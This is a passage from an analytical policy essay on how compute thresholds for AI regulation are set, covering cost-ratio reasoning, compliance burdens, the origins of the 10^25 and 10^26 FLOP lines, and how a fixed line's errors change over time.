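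| Error-cost ratio (b/h) | Midpoint known to be 10^27 | Midpoint 10^26 or 10^28 | Midpoint 10^25 or 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1/10 | 10^26.2 | 10^25.5 | 10^24.5 |
| 1/100 | 10^25.5 | 10^24.7 | 10^23.7 |
| 1/1000 | 10^24.7 | 10^23.9 | 10^22.9 |

If both errors cost the same, uncertainty makes no difference. If missing a dangerous model costs more, uncertainty lowers the line, because the chance that danger begins early matters more than the chance that it begins late. At a ratio of 1/100, being unsure of the midpoint by two orders of magnitude either way lowers the line almost 60-fold. (If burdening a harmless model were the costlier error, uncertainty would raise the line instead.)

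This is a real argument for a cautious threshold, but it is easy to abuse. When the ratio is 1/100, someone who is 95% sure that the midpoint is 10^27 FLOP, and gives the other 5% to 10^24, should set the threshold at 10^23.5. The threshold is that low almost entirely because of the 5% scenario. Experience can rule out some of these scenarios. If the midpoint were 10^24, about 95% of models at 10^25 FLOP would be dangerous. Epoch AI had already listed 33 models above that level by mid-2025, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were dangerous.

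### What it costs to cover a harmless model

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department estimated that the reports required by Biden's order would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). Under the rules it proposed, companies would have had to notify the department every quarter about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The department thought that between 0 and 15 companies were above its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and concluded that the rules would not significantly affect small businesses.

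Split among 15 companies, 5,000 hours is about 330 hours each, or two months of work for one person. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would be about $67,000 a year per company. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so the reports would have added around 0.1% to that cost.

That estimate covers only reporting, and the EU's duties for systemic-risk models take much more work. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. On an investment of $100 million, that would be between $70,000 and $1.34 million. The Future Society made the estimate before the Act was final, using the strictest set of requirements then under negotiation, and says its assumptions were very conservative. But it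 was campaigning for stricter rules for models from 10^24 FLOP upwards, so it had a reason to want a low figure.

Others think the burden is more serious. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says that many models that have crossed or may cross the EU threshold are much smaller than the best-known ones, and that the Act significantly raises their compliance costs and makes them less competitive. Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, that the Commerce Department's thresholds could burden open-source projects.

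Both sides could be right, because some compliance costs don't depend on the size of the model. Suppose compliance costs a flat $1 million. Heim and Koessler's figures imply computing costs of about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP, $7 million at 10^25 and $0.7 million at 10^24. Compliance would then add about 1.4% to the computing bill at 10^26, 14% at 10^25 and 140% at 10^24. So b may be trivial for the companies that a high line covers but crippling for those that a lower line would add.

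*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) explains that each case can have its own cut-off when errors are worse in some cases than in others. The American state laws do something similar by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. The same duties are worth imposing on a small developer only if its model is more likely to be dangerous, or could do more harm, than a large developer's.

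### How much harm coverage averts

h is much harder to estimate than b. It depends on how much damage a dangerous model could do, how likely it is to do that damage, and how much of the damage the legal duties would prevent. Heim and Koessler point out that estimates of AI risk rely on models and expert judgement because there is very little historical data and a vast number of scenarios to consider.

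Invented figures show how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose the damage would be between $10 billion and $1 trillion, the chance that a dangerous model causes it is between 0.1% and 10%, and the duties would prevent between 1% and 50% of it. Multiplying the low figures gives $100,000 of averted harm, and multiplying the high ones gives $50 billion. If coverage costs $1 million per model, the line falls at about 10^23.4 on the invented curve under the high estimate. Under the low estimate, no line is worth setting, because covering even a model known to be dangerous would cost more than the harm it averted.

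The term h includes only the harm that coverage would prevent, so a terrible potential catastrophe does not by itself justify a low threshold. California's duty to publish a transparency report, for example, prevents harm only if someone reads the report and acts on it, or if writing it makes the developer more careful. If the duties do very little, the answer is to improve them, because lowering the threshold would only extend ineffective duties to more models.

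#### When examiners run out of time

Coverage also averts less harm if the people who examine the models are overloaded. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in hospitals and other services, where an algorithm flags people who may need help but only some can get it. In one of its examples, the algorithm ranks 100 people perfectly by need, and each person asks for help with a probability of 60% if flagged and 10% if not. The service should flag the top 60% when it can help 40 people, but only the top 30% when it can help 10, because otherwise people with less need take places from people with more.

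The same can happen with AI models. In the invented example of 200 models, suppose examiners could study only 20 models a year and picked them at random from those above the line. On average, they would examine 5 dangerous models under the raised line, 4 under the original line and 2 under the lowered one, even though the lowered line covers every dangerous model.

Once the examiners have no time to spare, covering another model helps only if it is more likely to be dangerous than the average model already covered. Under the original line in that example, the average is 20%, far above the cut-off of 1% or 0.1% that follows from the cost ratios in the worked example. When examiners are overloaded, covering a harmless model may cost its developer very little and still do a lot of damage, because it takes up time that a dangerous model needed.

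If examiners start with the models that look most dangerous, extra low-priority models do little harm. Overload also matters less for duties that developers carry out themselves, such as testing a model before release. But Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold is burdensome for regulators who want to verify companies' reports properly. A government that lowers its threshold without hiring more examiners may therefore catch fewer dangerous models.

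### A precedent in drug approval

Drug regulators also weigh two errors, and they have much better data. They can approve a drug that doesn't work, exposing patients to side effects for nothing, or reject one that works. In the usual kind of trial, an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that cut-off would be if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set it to minimise the expected harm from both errors.

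An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), shows how they estimated the harm from each error. They took the number of deaths from each disease, added a measure of the disability it causes, and divided by the number of people who have it or died from it to get a severity between 0 and 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment, measured in the same way, scored 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving an ineffective one. For prostate cancer, rejecting an effective drug does slightly less harm than approving an ineffective one.

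They also assumed that a new drug had an even chance of working, then calculated the trial size and cut-off with the lowest expected cost. In the final version, the best cut-off was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this standard, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

Running the calculation backwards shows how harmful each error would have to be for an existing cut-off to be the right one. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, a typical trial with the 2.5% cut-off would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. Such a disease would be milder than any of the 25 leading causes of death they studied. They say the usual numbers came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product matters much less than wrongly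 rejecting a cure.

This is a useful model for compute thresholds because a regulator who uses it must state how much harm each error does, and anyone who dislikes the result can then say which estimate is wrong. It also shows that caution can justify either a stricter or a looser rule. A strict cut-off protects patients from side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. Strict rules on AI similarly protect people from dangerous models but may delay useful ones, including models that help to develop medicines.

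But the comparison is limited, because clinical trials are designed so that statisticians know how often an ineffective drug will pass, whereas nobody knows how often a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be dangerous. Disease statistics also describe deaths that have happened, while the worst harms from AI have no track record. A commentary published by FEE, an American free-market group, objects that the drug calculation treats the supply of new drugs as fixed, although more expensive trials lead companies to develop fewer drugs. An estimate of b that counts only paperwork has the same flaw if the rules stop some developers from training useful models.

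### Above, at or below the frontier

Legislators have chosen compute thresholds without calculating anything like this. Heim and Koessler instead describe three places to put a threshold relative to the frontier, meaning the largest training runs of the time. The table gives their ranges for mid-2024, which move up as training runs grow. The last column reverses the drug calculation to give the error-cost ratios that would make a threshold in each range the best one on the invented curve with a known midpoint of 10^27.

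| Position | Range in mid-2024 | Main attraction | Error it accepts | Implied error-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | Concentrates on the few models most likely to have new and unpredictable dangers | May miss existing models that are dangerous | 1/20 to 1 |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | Lets governments check what developers say about today's best models | Covers some models that prove harmless, may miss smaller dangerous ones | 1/400 to 1/20 |
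| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | Leaves a large margin of safety | Covers many models that prove harmless | 1/8,100 to 1/400 |

Biden's order set a threshold above the frontier when it was issued, and the EU set its threshold at the frontier. According to Heim and Koessler, a regulator should choose 10^26 only if it believes no existing model has worrying capabilities, even after post-training. They call a threshold below the frontier "a very cautious approach", but think it could be justified if society adapts too slowly to more capable models.

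The implied ratios depend entirely on an invented curve, but they are useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A line at 10^26 corresponds to a ratio of about 1/20. If covering a harmless model costs $1 million, this ratio implies that covering a dangerous one averts only $20 million of harm, which is tiny for a catastrophe. So a legislator who worries about catastrophes and still prefers 10^26 must think that danger begins at higher compute than on this curve, that the duties avert very little harm, or that the burden is much greater than the official estimate suggests. Each view is defensible, but they lead to different policies. A legislator who thinks the duties avert little harm should want better duties, while one who thinks danger begins at higher compute should be content with the present ones.

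### The case for precaution

The most cautious approach sets the line far below any model that seems dangerous, because nobody knows where danger begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* takes this approach. The institute, an American nonprofit, wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval for them and accept monitoring.

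The line would be 10^24 FLOP, a little below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and a run of that size costs around a million dollars. The institute doesn't think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, even though they used far more compute. But it argues that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and that a dangerous system may be impossible to contain once it exists. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It also expects the treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, by which time better methods would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable.

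The cost-ratio rule supports much of this reasoning. Uncertainty about where danger begins lowers the line when missing a dangerous model is the worse error, and the harm the institute has in mind can outweigh even the very high cost of a ban. On the invented curve, 10^24 corresponds to a ratio of about 1/8,100. If each harmless model that the ban prevents would have been worth $10 billion, stopping a dangerous one would have to avert about $81 trillion in harm to justify a line at 10^24. That is less than the world economy produces in a year, and anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would put the harm much higher.

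The fog argument provides no stopping point, because if the harm is large enough, even a minute chance of danger at 10^23 or 10^22 FLOP would justify a ban there too. The institute avoids this by considering what a ban would lose after all. It says a line set too low would leave a huge amount of value unused, and it would start monitoring at 10^22 so that hobbyists don't cross the line by accident. It would also let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These are sensible ways to reduce b, but they make the choice of 10^24 depend on a judgement about how likely superintelligence is at that level. The institute calls its numbers a best guess and says that adopting them would be a gamble.

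Braking in fog also delays a driver by only a few minutes, while the losses from a ban on training grow the longer it lasts. The ban is justified only if there is a real chance of superintelligence at these levels of compute and people use the time to learn how to build it safely. Light duties are much easier to justify as a precaution. If covering a harmless model costs $67,000 in staff time, even a small chance of averting a serious accident justifies it, as long as the examiners can handle the reports.

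### The case against burdens

The opposite argument is that a low threshold would burden many developers for no good reason. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that more than 200 models had been trained with over 10^23 FLOP, compared with two in 2017. It concludes that a threshold below the frontier is unwarranted for now, because smaller general-purpose models have not yet posed extreme risks and covering them would burden developers and regulators.

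Their record is reassuring but limited evidence of safety. If 200 similar models have all turned out to be harmless, then by a standard statistical bound, the chance of the next one being dangerous is probably below about 1.5%. With an error-cost ratio of 1/100, the cut-off for coverage is about 1%, so even a perfect record over 200 models would not quite justify leaving the next one out. With a ratio of 1/1000, it would take about 3,000 harmless models to justify that. A model that has caused no disaster yet may still be dangerous, so the record is stronger evidence about light harms, which would have shown up by now, than about the rare catastrophes that the thresholds are mainly about.

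The objection that a threshold burdens small developers is stronger when the threshold is lower. It is weak against the American thresholds, since anyone who can afford tens of millions of dollars for one training run can also pay someone for two months of compliance work. It has some force at the EU's 10^25, where the compute for a run cost about $7 million in 2024 and the duties are heavier. At 10^24 it is very strong, because the developers include small companies and perhaps university groups, and a fixed cost of $1 million could determine whether they train a model at all.

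Open-source developers often earn little from a model that others can use for free, so the same compliance cost burdens them more. But once people have downloaded a dangerous model, its developer can't take it back. Both b and h may therefore be higher for an open model than for a closed one of the same size, so the higher burden alone doesn't show that the law should treat open models more leniently.

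The size of the lost benefits also depends on what the law requires. A developer is unlikely to abandon a $100 million project because its cost rises by 1%, but a ban stops every model above the line, including the useful ones. So it makes little sense to count the full value of the covered models as a loss from a reporting rule, or to defend a ban by citing the low cost of filing a report.

### Do stricter duties call for a higher line?

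Heim and Koessler propose that, all else equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold. This holds only when the cost of the requirements, b, rises faster than the harm they avert, h. Stricter requirements cost more, and a higher b raises the threshold, but they usually avert more harm as well. If a new set of requirements costs twice as much and averts twice as much harm, the ratio of b to h is unchanged and the threshold should stay where it is.

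Stricter duties probably call for a higher threshold in most cases, because legislators can start with the duties that achieve the most for the least money. Telling the government about a training run is cheap and may be very useful, while a tenth round of safety testing is expensive and may find little that the first nine missed. But suppose legislators replace a form that does little good with a test that costs ten times as much and averts a thousand times as much harm. The threshold should then go down, even though the duties have become stricter.

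The existing laws don't follow the principle. The EU imposes heavier duties than California but sets its compute threshold ten times lower. This could still be consistent if the EU's duties prevent enough extra harm to justify their cost, or if the two legislatures have different aims or disagree about where danger begins.

The principle works better if each duty gets its own line, based on the cost and benefit that duty adds. Suppose that notifying the government costs $10,000 and averts about $10 million of expected harm from a dangerous model, while a full safety evaluation costs another $1 million and averts another $100 million. The ratios of cost to averted harm are roughly 1/1000 and 1/100, so on the invented curve developers should have to notify the government from 10^24.7 FLOP and evaluate their models from 10^25.5 FLOP. A single line for both duties would be too high for notification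 or too low for evaluation.

Some proposals already have two levels of requirements. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers of models trained with less compute would have to register them in advance and run benchmark tests, while developers of models trained with more would need a safety plan and a permit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would require monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and ban training only above 10^24 FLOP.

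## Why the thresholds are powers of ten

Officials chose the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds within six weeks of each other in late 2023, when the best-known frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-4, trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The thresholds are the nearest powers of ten below and above that figure. The EU's negotiators, who wanted to cover the leading models of the day, chose 10^25, while the drafters of President Biden's executive order were looking ahead to unreleased models and chose 10^26. Neither number comes from a published calculation of risk.

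### Where 10^26 came from

The day after Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called 10^26 an "arbitrary threshold". It noted that GPT-4 had reportedly needed about a fifth as much compute and that no released model seemed to exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler say the order's thresholds were meant for future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

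The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The figure was only a stopgap, because the order told the Commerce Department to write its own technical criteria and update them regularly. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had used the same figure as an example of a possible threshold. The drafters may have taken it from there, but the order cites no source.

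California's legislators then used the same number in SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, defended the threshold in a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, as "a clear way to exclude" many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. That is a reason to set the threshold above existing models, but 7 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 would also have been above them.

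### Where 10^25 came from

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its draft had no special tier for the most powerful models. In October 2023, Spain, which was negotiating on behalf of the member states, circulated a plan with three tiers. According to a statement from the French AI association Hub France IA (2024), one tier was for "very capable foundation models", which would be defined by computing power. Google (2023) argued in a position paper that thresholds based on compute or user numbers were unsuitable. Euractiv reported that the European Parliament's lead negotiators circulated their own first set of criteria on 8 November.

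The talks then stalled, and a week before the deal France, Germany and Italy were still asking for self-regulation with minimal requirements, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (2023). The final session began on the afternoon of 6 December, and the negotiators resolved the issue within the first 22 hours, Agence Europe reported. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* also places the agreement on computing power after the first day.

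At a press briefing the following Monday, a Commission official said the number was meant to capture the frontier models of the time, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. But the negotiators had apparently not discussed whether it would cover GPT-4, Gemini or any other existing model. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* gives the same account. The omission is odd, because the obvious way to check a threshold is to see which models exceed it. The official said the scientific literature associated numbers of this size with the most advanced models, and left companies to work out whether their own models exceeded the threshold.

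Philipp Hacker (2023), a law professor, wrote on 9 December that the 10^25 threshold was too high, because as far as he knew only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. He and the Commission seem to have agreed on roughly which models the threshold covered but disagreed on whether that was enough.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a later set of questions and answers, repeats that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models but doesn't explain the number. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's research centre, wrote only that it was "likely established" for that purpose. They would presumably have cited a derivation if they had known of one.

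### What one power of ten amounts to

Setting the threshold at 10^26 operations instead of 10^25 makes the smallest covered training run ten times as expensive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the cost in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024). An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, and Clark assumed that training achieves 40% of that. Each chip therefore performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 34.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $69 million.

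| Estimate | Cost at 10^25 | Cost at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler, H100 chips at $1.80 an hour | $7 million | $70 million |
| Clark, H100 chips at $2 an hour | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| Clark, the same with 50% added for bugs and failed runs | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| Clark, older A100 chips at $0.80 an hour | $12 million | $119 million |

The Commission estimates that a model at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros, which is higher than Heim and Koessler's estimate. Heim and Koessler count only the chips for the final training run, not staff or earlier experiments, and they call their chip price rather optimistic.

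Whichever estimate is right, the tenfold step greatly affects which companies are covered. Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million, including European ones such as Mistral. He predicted the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

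Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months. Two legislatures with the same aim could therefore set thresholds a factor of ten apart only because one passed its law a year and a half later.

The Commission also raised its lower threshold, the one for general-purpose models, by a power of ten. Its 2025 working paper set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines, published a few months later, set it at 10^23.

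### Would a more precise number be better?

One argument for round numbers is that nobody can measure compute precisely enough to justify anything finer. Erben and colleagues compare the two standard methods, the 6 × N × D formula and the calculation from chips and running time. The results usually agree to within a factor of two, even when estimators have to guess inputs such as the share of their rated speed the chips achieved, which is typically between 20% and 60%.

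Two estimates of a model's training compute can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, whether or not the threshold is a power of ten. If the EU had chosen 1.7 × 10^25, the regulator couldn't tell whether the law covered a model that one method put at 1.2 × 10^25 and the other at 2.4 × 10^25. The same thing can happen at 10^25, if the two estimates are 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. Inflection-2 is a real borderline case, because the law covers models *above* 10^25 and the developer's rounded figure for the model is exactly 10^25. Heim and Koessler count it as above the threshold.

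Developers can also estimate the training compute of their own models to much better than a factor of two. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which Erben and colleagues put at only about 6% from the rule-of-thumb figure. A second digit in a threshold would therefore be meaningful to a developer. The better objection to a threshold like 1.7 × 10^25 is that it would suggest somebody knows to two digits where danger begins, when nobody knows this even to within a factor of ten.

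The definition of an operation may matter more than measurement error. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler steps on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the compute estimate for such a model could fall from 6 × N × D to as little as 0.16 × N × D. A model that would otherwise count as 10^26 FLOP would then count as about 2.7 × 10^24, below both thresholds. They based this estimate on energy use rather than a count of operations, so it is only a rough guide.

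### Are the numbers arbitrary?

On a podcast in 2024, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 operations. This is a weak objection to a reporting rule, which would still let someone train the model.

A better objection to the numbers is that no known danger begins at 10^25 FLOP, which looks like a natural threshold only because people count in tens. If people counted in eights, the obvious round number near GPT-4 would be 8^28, or about 1.9 × 10^25, and Inflection-2 would be clearly below it. Two models trained with 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP are also practically the same. At the rate that Mertens and colleagues measured, the extra compute would raise a score of 50% on a knowledge test to just under 51%. Yet by default only the developer of the second model has the extra duties. A law should have a better reason than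 a round number for treating such similar cases so differently.

The usual reply is that any sharp line separates some nearly identical models, and a line at 1.3 × 10^25 would separate a different pair. Avoiding this would require dropping the number and judging each case by a general standard, which has its own drawbacks.

Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner analysed those costs in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). A precise rule brings the misfits and the predictability that Schauer describes, and it also makes disputes cheaper to settle. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed. Lawmakers who set a speed limit decide once, in advance, what counts as too fast, whereas the general ban leaves every driver to guess and every court to decide afresh. A precise rule takes more work to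 write but less to apply, so it is worth writing when it will apply to many similar cases.

A compute threshold most helps developers far below it, who can see immediately that the extra duties don't apply to them. It is less useful for the few dozen models anywhere near it, which a regulator could examine one by one. Under a law that mentioned only "advanced systems", many of the developers far below the threshold would need a lawyer to find out whether the duties applied. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests adding a compute threshold to policies that use such wording. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), published by the law firm Cravath, similarly warns that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation, though it also urges lawmakers to think harder about whether FLOP is the right measure.

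Kaplow's argument assumes that lawmakers work out where the line belongs before they write the rule. There is little sign that the EU's negotiators or Biden's drafters did much of this. The economics of rules therefore gives a good reason to set a numerical threshold, but it doesn't justify the particular numbers they chose.

#### The digit and the exponent

How much an arbitrary threshold matters depends on whether the exact digit or the power of ten is arbitrary. At the best threshold, covering a model and leaving it out have the same expected loss, and the two losses are still close for models slightly above or below it. Setting the threshold slightly too high or too low therefore does little harm.

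We can quantify this using the invented risk curve from the worked example of the cost-ratio rule. Suppose covering a harmless model costs $1 million and missing a dangerous one costs $100 million, the same ratio that put the best threshold at 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that each tenfold range of training compute contains 20 models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Position of the line | Expected cost compared with the best line |
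|---|---|
| 10^24 | $23 million more |
| 10^25 | $4 million more |
| 1.7 × 10^25 | $1 million more |
| 10^26 | $15 million more |
| 10^27 | $430 million more |

Rounding the best threshold to the nearest power of ten gives 10^25 and costs $4 million. A more precise threshold of 1.7 × 10^25 would save about $3 million of that. Choosing 10^27 would cost a hundred times as much as the rounding, because it would leave out many models that are quite likely to be dangerous.

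Rounding to the nearest power of ten moves a threshold by a factor of at most about 3.2. However, the people who set the actual thresholds published no estimate to round. Critics who complain that 10^25 is suspiciously round should therefore focus on the exponent instead. Legislators should be able to explain why it is 25 rather than 24 or 26, though they don't need to defend the 1 in front.

### Numerical lines in other laws

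The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That number was set at a tenth of the EU's population, and the law provides for changing it if the population changes. The choice is still somewhat arbitrary, because nobody can prove that a tenth is better than a twentieth. But most people can form an opinion about whether a platform that reaches one person in ten deserves special attention, while hardly anyone has an intuition about 10^25 FLOP.

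If a law leaves out the number, someone else may just have to choose it. The EU's data protection law requires a special assessment from organisations that process data "on a large scale". According to Heim and Koessler, the member states had to specify what that meant and chose different thresholds, most of them based on the number of people whose data is involved.

American banking law shows that a large change to a threshold can matter where a small one would not. After the financial crisis, Congress applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the line to $250 billion, while allowing the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules from $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank would have faced tougher capital and liquidity requirements under the earlier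 framework, though people still disagree about whether they would have saved it. The fivefold increase affected the bank's requirements, but choosing $240 billion or $260 billion instead of $250 billion would have made no difference to it.

### Staying just below the line

A sharp line also gives people a reason to stop just short of it. Many French labour regulations begin at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that France has far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. The EU is trying to soften a similar jump in costs for companies that outgrow its definition of a small or medium-sized business by extending some of the privileges those businesses have under the AI Act to slightly larger companies, as PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* explains.

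Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily dodge a compute threshold because using less compute makes a model less capable, but the loss is large only when the cut is large. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, cutting a run from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP would lower a score of 50% to about 37%. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could get under the EU threshold by cutting a tenth of it, which would lower the score by only about one percentage point. If compliance costs $1 million and the run costs about $7 million, the developer would be tempted to make that cut.

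Public data make it hard to tell whether developers deliberately keep models just below the threshold. If they did, there would be a cluster of models just below the line and a gap just above it. But most developers don't disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are too rough to reveal such a pattern, because they would scatter a cluster at 9 × 10^24 across both sides of the line. Qwen-2.5 72B is a little below the EU line, but one model isn't enough to show a pattern. Epoch's list of models above the line shows that the leading developers weren't avoiding it in mid-2025, though they had less reason to then because the EU's duties hadn't started to apply.

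Trimming a training run slightly to stay below a threshold does limited harm, because the models that escape barely differ from those the threshold was never going to cover. Creative accounting could do more harm. Erben and colleagues warn that under every definition of training compute, developers can benefit from designs that comply technically but defeat the definition's purpose. They discuss a developer that builds one large model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Adding them up gives 10^26, but they recommend counting only the largest, which gives 10^25. They admit that a developer could use this method to hide compute, and say that regulators may have to reconsider it if that happens. In 2025 they saw no evidence that this would become common.

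## How the errors of a fixed line change over time

The effect of a compute threshold changes from year to year even if nobody amends it. Developers spend more on training and chips perform more operations per dollar, so more models cross the threshold. Better methods also get more capability out of each operation, so models below the threshold can do things that used to take enough compute to cross it. The same threshold may therefore seem too low to someone who counts the models above it and too high to someone who looks at what the models below it can do.

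### Budgets, chips and methods

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how money turns into performance in two steps. A developer invests i dollars, and the price-performance of hardware, f_h, converts them into b operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then converts the operations into performance, p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

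A compute threshold is a limit on b, the quantity in the middle. A larger investment or cheaper chips raise b, which can put a model over the threshold. A better algorithm raises p without changing b, so the model becomes more capable but stays on the same side of the threshold.

Most of the growth in b has come from spending. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year and spending on their hardware grows about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, spending therefore explains about 70% of the growth, with the rest due to cheaper chips and longer runs. At least one large developer's spending has kept up that pace. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although these figures include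 the cost of serving customers.

Falling hardware prices have a slower effect, but they affect even developers whose budgets never grow. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an improvement in price-performance of about 1.3-fold a year. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million in 2024. At that rate of improvement, the same run costs about $4.1 million in 2026 and $2.5 million in 2028. A company that spends $3 million on one training run every year would therefore be below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2026 and above it in 2028.

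### Do better algorithms put more models over the line?

Gains in algorithmic efficiency do not by themselves raise the number of models above a fixed threshold, though people often claim they do. Suppose a new method tripled every developer's efficiency and no developer changed the size of its training runs. Each run would use as many operations as before, so the number of models above 10^25 FLOP would stay the same. If developers were instead aiming for a particular level of capability, they would need only a third of the operations, and the number would fall.

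The claim is partly true, because efficiency can raise the count indirectly. Erben and colleagues say that the industry has tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of cutting its spending on compute. Better methods make each operation more valuable, which attracts investment that pushes models over the line.

Some software improvements also act like cheaper hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one part of a language model's calculations, which saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. A developer who rents chips by the hour can then fit more operations into the same budget and may cross a threshold as a result. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, this is an improvement in f_h, even though it comes from software.

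The two most detailed forecasts of model counts, one by Epoch AI and one by Kumar and Manning, both predict rapid growth without using algorithmic efficiency as an input. Efficiency may still influence the counts, because the spending trends that the forecasts extrapolate already include any investment that past efficiency gains attracted.

### Who gains access to a capability, and when

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of getting more performance per dollar. The *access effect* is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because it takes less investment. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys more performance, which also helps the biggest spenders.

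The paper's main illustration has three developers with constant budgets: a large company, a smaller one and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to train one, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By then the large company's models are far beyond X. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and spread to everyone else later.

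A fixed threshold works well for the first appearance of X, because that happens in a very large training run. How well it works for the spread depends on why X became cheaper. If only chips improved, the smaller company would still need as many operations as the large one did, so it would also cross the line and the law would cover its model. If algorithms improved, the smaller company could reach X with fewer operations and stay below the line. So the part of the access effect that comes from cheaper hardware adds to the regulator's workload, and the part from better algorithms causes under-inclusion.

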